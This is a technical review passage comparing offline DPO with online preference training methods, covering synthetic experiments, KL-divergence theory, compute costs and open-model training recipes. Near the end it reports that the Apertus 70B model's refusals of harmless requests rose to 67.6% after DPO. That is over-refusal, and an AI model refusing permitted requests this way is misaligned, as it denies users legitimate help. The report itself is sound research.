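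If the reward model explains the gap, its labels should help about equally with all three sources of responses, and refreshing the copy of the policy should add little. If fresh sampling explains it, refreshing the copy should help with either source of labels, and replacing the implicit reward with the reward model should make little difference. If only the combination helps a lot, a good reward model is most useful for correcting the policy's latest mistakes.

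Testing the generation-verification hypothesis would require varying how complicated the preferences are while keeping response length and reward-model accuracy the same. Longer tasks alone wouldn't distinguish it from the fresh-sampling view, because both predict a larger advantage for online training. Swamy and colleagues expect that larger advantage in multi-turn conversations and agent tasks, where writing requires more planning. The fresh-sampling view predicts it because longer tasks give a policy more opportunities to reach situations that the stored pairs don't cover.

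## When offline DPO keeps up with online training

How much online training helps should depend on the task, whether the gain comes more from fresh responses or from the reward model. If the starting model already writes nearly ideal responses, there is little left to find by sampling new ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using problems where they controlled how far the best responses were from the starting model's usual output.

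Tajwar and colleagues examined two features of training methods: sampling from the current policy, and pushing down the probability of worse responses, which they call a negative gradient. PPO and every form of DPO use a negative gradient, whereas fine-tuning on the chosen responses only pushes probabilities up. The researchers expected both features to matter most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. They also varied whether the stored pairs resembled the model's own output.

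### Tests with a known best response

In the simplest test, a model with 0.9 million parameters writes ten tokens from a vocabulary numbered 0 to 99. Its reward is the average score of the ten tokens, and token $a$ scores

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a-c}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

The best token, $c$, is 20 in the near version and 70 in the far one. The starting model mostly generates low-numbered tokens and generates token 20 about eight times as often as token 70. A response made up entirely of token 15 earns 0.78 in the near version and practically nothing in the far one.

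Fresher samples helped in both versions, but stale samples did much less harm when the best token was near. Among methods that drew no new samples, IPO beat pure imitation, again by a smaller margin in the near version. In the far version, offline IPO reached 0.82 out of a possible 1, while online IPO and PPO both reached 0.92.

The next tests used language models and preferences based only on length. In Min Length, the shorter response always wins. In Mode Length, the response closer to 203 tokens, the average length in the data, wins. Skew Length also favors short responses, but Tajwar and colleagues made 95% of its stored responses much shorter, so the data differs from the starting model's output. The online methods learned from a reward model trained on the stored pairs.

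In Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally, and fresher samples made no significant difference to PPO. In the other two tasks, PPO learned faster and wrote shorter responses when its samples were fresher. The table shows the average final length in tokens, where lower is better:

| Method | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online DPO | 1.0 | 0.0 |
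| PPO | 20.5 | 15.8 |

Offline DPO tied with online DPO on Min Length, which is surprising because the best response there is far from what the starting model writes. Both methods had nearly reached the shortest possible response, leaving no room for a further difference in quality. Online DPO got there faster, in 0.4 hours compared with 1.3 for offline DPO.

Offline DPO's lead over PPO is weaker evidence. PPO's results on Min Length varied widely, averaging 20.5 tokens with a reported spread of 25.4. PPO also had an adaptive KL penalty, which grows when the policy moves too far from the reference model, and writing one-token responses requires moving very far.

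### Why a distant optimum needs fresh samples

Suppose responses differ only in how detailed they are, and the starting model's responses average 20 on a scale of detail, with a standard deviation of 10. If people like a level of 25 best, about a third of the model's responses are within five points of that level, so a stored dataset contains plenty of good examples.

If people like a level of 100 best, that level is eight standard deviations above the average, and the model has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing such a response. The stored pairs show that 30 beats 20, but none compares 60 with 90.

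Online training can get there in steps. The most detailed of ten responses averages about 15 points above the mean. If each round of training moves the policy's average to that level without changing the spread, the average rises to 35 after one round and 97 after five.

This works only if the reward model judges the new responses correctly, even though its training pairs came from responses with lengths around 20. Tajwar and colleagues' tests made this easy, because the token test used the true reward and "shorter is better" is a simple rule to extend beyond the data.

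Offline DPO can also improve beyond the responses in its data if making the rejected responses less likely happens to make better ones more likely. This probably explains its success on Min Length, where raising the probability of the end-of-text marker shortens every response. Such a simple change is unlikely to produce better arguments or more accurate facts.

### Full-scale preference data

Tajwar and colleagues also tested each feature on ordinary preference tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, they trained Pythia-1.4B with REINFORCE and with an imitation method that gives more weight to high-reward responses. Both methods did better with fresher samples. Offline DPO improved models much more than fine-tuning on the chosen responses did, both on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. These results are evidence that both features help, but the direct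 comparisons of offline and online DPO come from the smaller artificial tasks.

The full-scale runs also suggest when offline DPO is more likely to work. On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, but on UltraFeedback it raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model used on UltraFeedback, Mistral, and to that dataset's more distinct responses, such as one from GPT-4 paired with one from GPT-3.5.

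They expect most real preference tasks to resemble the far case, because raters usually favor responses longer than those the model tends to write. This is consistent with most chat experiments, in which online training did better. But the condition is hard to use for prediction, because developers rarely know in advance what the best responses look like or how often their model would write them.

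### Concentrating probability on good responses

Tajwar and colleagues explain the value of both features by distinguishing mode-seeking from mode-covering training objectives, where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. A mode-seeking objective quickly concentrates probability on some of the good responses, while a mode-covering one pushes up the probability of all of them.

The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence between the policy $p$ and the best possible policy $q$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalizes bad responses but hardly penalizes leaving out some good ones. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the best policy's responses, so it penalizes any omission. Maximizing the objective that DPO and RLHF share is equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence,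 while imitating stored good responses minimizes a forward divergence.

Suppose each response has its own adjustable score. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the log-probability of response $y$ by the following amounts, leaving out a constant that is the same for every response:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\big(q(y)-p(y)\big) \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(y)\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

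For example, take two equally good responses, one of which the policy already writes often, and one bad response. With $\eta = 1$, a single step has these effects:

| Response | Best policy | Before | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, already common | 45% | 40% | 47% | 56% |
| Good, rare | 45% | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Bad | 10% | 50% | 37% | 32% |

The reverse step removes more probability from the bad response and gives most of it to the good response that was already common. The forward step raises the probability of the rare good response more. With enough training, both would reach the same policy in this example, but real runs usually stop earlier.

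DPO doesn't directly minimize the reverse divergence when it trains on stored pairs, but Tajwar and colleagues argue that it still seeks modes, because the probability taken from rejected responses goes mainly to responses that are already likely under the policy. Their theorem is fairly weak, since it proves only that pushing down rejected responses helps for some set of pairs, not for every dataset. The argument does suggest why pushing down rejected responses works well with fresh sampling. Pushing them down moves probability quickly, and fresh samples show whether it moved to good responses.

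Mode-seeking also has a drawback. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training with a reverse KL penalty concentrates the policy on reasoning that the reference model already favors, leaving less probability for rarer alternatives. Online training may therefore also miss a distant optimum if the policy never samples anything on the way to it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a language model can concentrate on one valid answer by learning a single next token at each position, whereas spreading probability correctly over all valid answers requires coordinating its choices at every branch. Minimizing the forward KL divergence is the obvious remedy, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this would require samples from the best policy, which are unavailable, and instead approximates the minimization within each group of sampled responses.

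### Ties and DPO wins in other studies

A tie with online training means little if the online run went badly. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models with DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and the same 8B reward model. DPO learned from pairs that the starting model wrote before training. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for models that write out their reasoning before answering:

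| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after SFT | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

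DPO beat PPO only when training started from the Qwen base model, where PPO ended slightly below its starting score. GRPO reached 36.4 with the same base model and reward model, so DPO won there because the PPO run failed. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods extensively, which could also have held DPO back.

The gap between DPO and GRPO fits Tajwar and colleagues' account. It was 3 to 6 points for models that had been through SFT, but 13.5 and 24.4 points for the two base models. Base models rarely write good chat responses, so the pairs they produce contain few good examples.

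#### When the reward model misses something important

DPO looked better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. Among SFT-trained models, with and without written reasoning, it beat GRPO in seven of eight comparisons and PPO in five. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and written reasoning, accuracy fell from 72.3% after SFT to 69.3% with DPO, 57.1% with GRPO and 54.9% with PPO.

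Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this result to the reward model, which has trouble checking whether a response obeys a rule such as avoiding commas. DPO stayed within about three points of the SFT model in seven of the eight cases, so it won mostly by changing the model's ability to follow such rules less. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is misspecified, but their theorem doesn't explain this win because DPO's pairs came from the same reward model.

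This advantage looks real, but it is limited to avoiding damage. A developer who can't measure everything that matters might reasonably prefer a method that optimizes the available reward less aggressively. But stopping PPO or GRPO earlier, or strengthening the KL penalty, might give the same protection.

#### When PPO is the weaker online method

*D2PO* (2024) compared offline DPO, PPO and online DPO on four artificial tasks, with 50,000 labeled pairs for each. Both online methods used a fixed reward model trained on those pairs. The scores below measure the true reward, so higher is better:

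| Task | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Include words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Solve arithmetic step by step | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Offline DPO beat PPO on two of the four tasks, one of them very narrowly, but online DPO did best on all four. If offline DPO had been compared only with PPO, online training would have seemed to bring no benefit on those two tasks. The policies were small, with 1.3 billion parameters in the arithmetic task and 125 million in the other three, so the sizes of the gaps may be different for larger models.

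Even the online DPO scores probably understate what online training can do. During training, the fixed reward model became less accurate on the policy's new responses, with accuracy at times falling to around 50%, no better than guessing. Moving toward a distant optimum is much harder when the reward model can't reliably be used to identify better responses. D2PO addresses this by collecting some new labels during training and using them to update the reward model.

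#### When a stronger model wrote the stored responses

Offline DPO can also outperform online training when its data contains responses that the policy would rarely write itself. In *InCo-DPO*, an SFT version of Mistral 7B scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval after training on stored pairs of responses by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than after training on pairs of its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training, did better with their own responses.

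The Mistral result is useful to anyone with access to a much stronger model, but it isn't a matched comparison of offline and online training. The stored pairs include text from a model about ten times as large. The test on the model's own responses used only one batch, sampled from the starting model, so it doesn't show how well continued sampling would have done.

Offline DPO can also work well with cheap preference pairs from weak models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, DPO on pairs of responses from a 3B Qwen model and a 1.5B model raised the average score of the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Showing that offline DPO matches online training would also require an online run from the same SFT model.

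#### The most credible tie

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares the two methods in building a general assistant and reports that PPO's average score was similar to DPO's but slightly lower. The developers tried four KL penalties and two warm-up settings for PPO, with one learning rate, and described the setup as untuned. They wrote that more computation or tuning might well have raised PPO's score.

PPO might have done somewhat better with a $\lambda$ of 1, which gave Ahmadian and colleagues their highest training reward, instead of 0.95. But most of the PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* are also consistent with a near-tie, so that result is plausible for this kind of model when the reward comes from a learned reward model. Tülu 3's developers kept DPO for preference training and used PPO mainly where a program could check the answers.

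## Compute costs and the choices of open-model developers

A fair comparison of offline DPO and online RLHF has to consider what a team could do with the compute that DPO saves. Budgets also affect which methods developers adopt. Tülu 3's developers kept DPO for preference training partly because PPO needed more compute and did no better in their tests.

### What each method pays for

| Cost | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
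|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | Before training, or none with a public dataset | Throughout training | Throughout training | Throughout training |
| Scoring responses | Before training | Throughout training | Throughout training | Throughout training |
| Networks in training | Policy | Policy | Policy, value network | Policy |
| Frozen networks | Reference model | Reference model, reward model or judge | Reference model, reward model | Reward model or a checking program, often a reference model |

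Online methods may also keep the older copy of the policy that generated the responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) includes this copy among the models a training step needs.

A network in training takes far more memory than a frozen one, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every weight. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center. A saved copy of the 70B model takes about 1.2 terabytes with the optimizer's numbers and 132 gigabytes without them. PPO's value network, which is trained alongside the policy, therefore needs much more memory than a frozen reward model of the same size.

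Building a dataset of stored preference pairs can also take a lot of compute. To make about 246,000 pairs, the Apertus team had 24 models answer every prompt, which produced 6.2 million responses. A 235B judge then rated each response on four qualities, for about 25 million ratings. Online DPO on the 8B Apertus model needed about 2.9 million responses, and a 27B judge rated each one once. The offline dataset took about twice as many responses and more than eight times as many ratings. But a team can reuse stored pairs in every later run, while each online run needs new responses and ratings.

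#### A worked example

In the experiments for *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (a node is one machine with several GPUs), and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO therefore used about 56 node-hours, 14 times as many as DPO. These are run times, so they probably leave out the time spent training the reward model and collecting the preference pairs.

Such ratios and Li's 46-fold gap in training time depend heavily on software. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating a batch of 1,024 responses took about 60 seconds on four GPUs with a common training library. A library built for generation took 11.5 seconds on one GPU, so it was about 21 times as fast per GPU.

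Noukhovitch and colleagues also timed each step of online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, with one GPU generating responses and seven training the policy. Generation took 21 seconds per step and training took 33, so a run of 233 steps takes 210 minutes if the two alternate. They didn't run offline DPO, but a run over the same number of pairs would need only the training time, about 128 minutes on seven GPUs. By this estimate, online DPO uses nearly twice as much GPU time as offline DPO. If the eighth GPU generates the next batch while the others train, the online run takes about 150 minutes and uses only about a third more GPU time than offline. The gap is larger if the measured training time includes scoring, but it is still likely to be far below 14-fold.

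### Spending the savings on offline DPO

At Tülu 3's prices, a team could tune DPO over 14 runs for the cost of one PPO run. The Apertus team tried 60 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size on an earlier 8B model. The ten best improved on the SFT model by 3.5 to 4.1 points, so most of the tuning gain was easy to find. The team then tried a version of the loss that divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. The best setting gained 5.5 points, but six of the 16 combinations in the first search with this loss brought no improvement.

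The extra 1.4 points are comparable to PPO's 1.2-point lead over DPO in the UltraFeedback experiment of Ivison and colleagues, who did not measure compute. The benchmarks differ, and picking the best of many runs overstates the gain. Still, an offline method is more competitive with 14 runs than with one.

More preference pairs could also help, if the team can get them. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, switching from UltraFeedback to the larger TuluDPO dataset added 2.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Extra passes over the same pairs are less promising, since offline DPO performed worse in protein experiments by Kalisz and colleagues despite training for about 15 times as long.

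Another round of DPO on new responses is probably a better use of the compute, although the team would then no longer be training offline. In the dialogue test of Zhang, Zhou and Cai, three rounds took about three times as long as offline DPO and raised the win rate by about nine percentage points.

### Generating and training at the same time

In ordinary online training, the GPUs that train the policy wait for new responses, and the GPUs that generate responses wait for the updated policy. Asynchronous training removes most of this waiting. While the policy trains on one batch, a slightly older copy generates the next, so the policy always trains on responses from a version at least one update behind it.

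Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether this lowers quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs with a reward model that had learned from GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written responses:

| Training | Win rate | Minutes | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 31.8% | – | 198 |
| Online DPO, alternating | 57.2% | 213 | 286 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 154 | 291 |
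| PPO, alternating | 53.0% | 507 | 220 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 446 | 229 |

Asynchronous training took 28% less time than synchronous training for online DPO, without lowering the win rate, and 12% less for PPO. The paper's main text gives a different saving for online DPO of 38%, from 230 minutes to 142.

The choice of loss had a larger effect on training time. PPO took more than twice as long as online DPO because training the value network takes time and its memory use requires smaller batches. PPO's lower win rate is harder to interpret because PPO reached a similar reward with much shorter responses, and GPT-4o's judgments may have been biased toward longer ones.

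#### How the loss affects the savings

Training on old responses is useful only if the loss still works well with them. In a test on Reddit summaries with Pythia 410M, Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch of responses from 1 to 64. PPO did best with fresh responses, but both PPO and RLOO got worse as the responses got older. Online DPO declined much less and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at 64 updates. Larger policies were less affected by older responses, but larger reward models didn't help.

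Imitating the better of two responses also worked poorly with old data, so Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between responses makes it robust to such data. Tang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse: shuffling the data hurt their contrastive loss but not imitation. Imitation depends directly on the quality of the responses, which differed between the two experiments. The shuffled data came from a complete online run and included responses from the final, much better policy, whereas the old data contained only responses from weaker, earlier policies.

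Teams can also use idle GPUs for extra generation or training. When training was the slower step, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four summaries per post instead of two and trained on the best and worst. The policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps, and the run was 2.5 times as fast as alternating training. When generation was the slower step, extra updates on each batch raised the win rate of the smaller models. Both changes moved the policy further from the SFT model, so the speedup is smaller when policies are compared at equal KL divergence.

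On grade-school math, online DPO with a 1B model scored 52.2% in 218 minutes, and RLOO scored 50.0% in 385 minutes. Both sampled four answers per problem, but DPO trained on only two of them. Discarding half the answers therefore saved over 40% of the time without lowering accuracy. Asynchronous online DPO scored 52.6% in 129 minutes.

#### Longer responses and greater delays

Responses have become much longer since 2024, so waiting for them to finish wastes more compute. Lambert points out that when a reasoning model answers a batch of prompts, one answer may take far longer than the rest and hold up the whole batch. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a system that generates responses and trains the model in parallel, which means it trains on some responses from earlier versions of the model. The paper finds that this has a negligible effect once the loss corrects for the responses' age.

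The correction can itself become a problem when the delay is long. It multiplies each response's contribution by a weight $w$, which compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it. A few responses can end up with enormous weights. The effective sample size measures how many responses still influence the update:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

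The effective sample size of 64 equally weighted responses is 64. If one response has a weight of 64 and the others have a weight of 1, it falls to about 4. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a drop in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates in GRPO and REINFORCE. They lowered the learning rate when it dropped and chose a baseline to reduce the noise, and training then stayed stable with responses up to 128 steps old. The DPO loss doesn't use these weights, which may be another reason DPO coped well with old responses.

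*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses a loss designed for old data and reports training at least four times as fast, with better results than strong baselines such as online DPO. *Periodic Asynchrony* avoids stale responses by overlapping generation and training only within a step. These methods speed up online training, but the studies compare them with other online methods, so they don't show how well offline DPO would do with the same compute.

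### What developers chose

Meta chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3 in 2024 because it needed less compute and performed better in the company's tests. The choice was mainly about the loss function rather than offline training. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 as an example of an iterative approach that generates and labels responses in batches.

Tülu 3's developers gave similar reasons later that year. Each further attempt to tune PPO would have required another long run and possibly another reward model, and they found reward models hard to evaluate. Online DPO was not yet an obvious alternative for open developers. In mid-2024, Interconnects reported that everyone was recommending variants of it but it hadn't produced meaningfully better models.

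*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Think and Instruct models go through SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The preference stage of the Think model uses delta learning, which relies on the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. DPO and online reinforcement learning are therefore successive stages in this recipe rather than alternatives.

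The Apertus 1.5 models of 2026 were trained in the reverse order, with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards before DPO. Both orders produced usable models, but the Apertus ablations don't compare the two.

By this time, one online preference run used only a small share of a large project's compute. Online DPO took under 12 hours for both Apertus models, on 24 nodes for the 8B model and 144 nodes for the 70B model. At four GPUs per node, that is at most about 1,200 and 6,900 GPU-hours, or roughly half a percent of what the team used for further pretraining of each model. Compute still limits how many experiments a team can run. For the 70B model, the team sampled eight responses per prompt instead of 12 to reduce the compute needed for generation.

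### Offline, online and combined DPO in Apertus 1.5

For the 8B model, the Apertus team compared four versions of DPO from one intermediate SFT checkpoint. The mixture adds stored pairs to each online update. The development benchmarks guided the team's decisions, and the held-out ones did not:

| Training | Development average | Held-out average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.4 | 49.3 | 20.4 |
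| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 | 49.9 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 | 38.6 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 | 49.4 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 | 41.1 |

Online DPO scored 0.6 points higher than offline DPO on the development benchmarks and 1.2 points higher on the held-out ones. The combinations scored higher still, but much of their held-out lead over online DPO comes from one of the six benchmarks, a science test called GPQA. The results list only one score per setting, so they don't show how much scores would vary across repeated runs.

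In the Apertus comparison, offline DPO beat online DPO by 11 points on AlpacaEval, but it clearly lost in the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. A likely reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues used the starting model's own output as the stored responses, while most of the chosen responses in the Apertus data came from much larger models. The Apertus comparison also changes the judge and the form of the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses.

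In an earlier set of runs, online DPO appeared to gain 4.4 points over the SFT model, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO. But because of a programming error, the initial policy had written all the "online" responses, so fresh sampling can't explain the difference.

The team eventually used online DPO alone for the 8B model. On the final SFT checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, and the mixture's small earlier gains didn't justify the extra data and training stages.

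#### Results at 70 billion parameters

The online DPO settings that worked best for the 8B model cut the earlier 70B Apertus model's average response from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered its coding scores from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty prevented most of this damage, so reusing a small model's settings on a larger one can make online DPO look worse than it is in a comparison.

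The team then compared the methods on Apertus 1.5 70B after reinforcement learning:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Knowledge | Length in tokens | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after reinforcement learning) | 54.0 | 19.5 | 59.4 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Offline DPO | 56.1 | 39.5 | 56.4 | 501 | 10.6% |
| Online DPO | 55.5 | 24.2 | 61.7 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Mixture | 55.6 | 24.4 | 61.7 | 242 | 1.1% |

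Offline DPO has the highest average, but its lead depends on chat. If chat makes up three of 37 benchmarks, as in the team's release tests, chat alone gives offline DPO an advantage of about 1.2 points in the average, twice its overall lead over online DPO. Offline DPO's responses were also more than twice as long, which may have influenced the judges. Online DPO did better on knowledge and instruction following and produced far fewer degenerate outputs.

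The released 70B model was trained with offline DPO to restore longer responses, and then with online DPO. The comparison above doesn't include this sequence. In the release tests, the two stages together raised the development average from 55.3 to 61.2 but the held-out average only from 55.7 to 56.4. The held-out tests don't include chat, where the gains were largest.

The averages also leave out increased refusals, a side effect of training. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 70B model refused 2.9% after SFT, 24.7% after reinforcement learning, and 67.6% after the DPO stage that followed. DPO accounted for most of the increase, though some of these requests are reasonable to refuse.

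### Why developers drop a stage

Open-model developers test methods at full scale, on models that people will use, and have a strong incentive to find out what works. But their training recipes also reflect limits on time and tools. The Apertus team left tool-use prompts out of reinforcement learning because the servers that ran the tools were too slow. The 8B model's scores were still rising when reinforcement learning ended, so longer training might have changed what was left for DPO to improve.

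A released recipe can mislead readers about whether a method works on large models. The team's final alignment stage for the 8B model was self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on written feedback about its own responses. They dropped this stage for the 70B model because it damaged math performance. After the release, they traced the damage to inconsistent tokenizer settings between the DPO and SDPO runs. With the settings corrected, SDPO training was stable and brought a modest gain.
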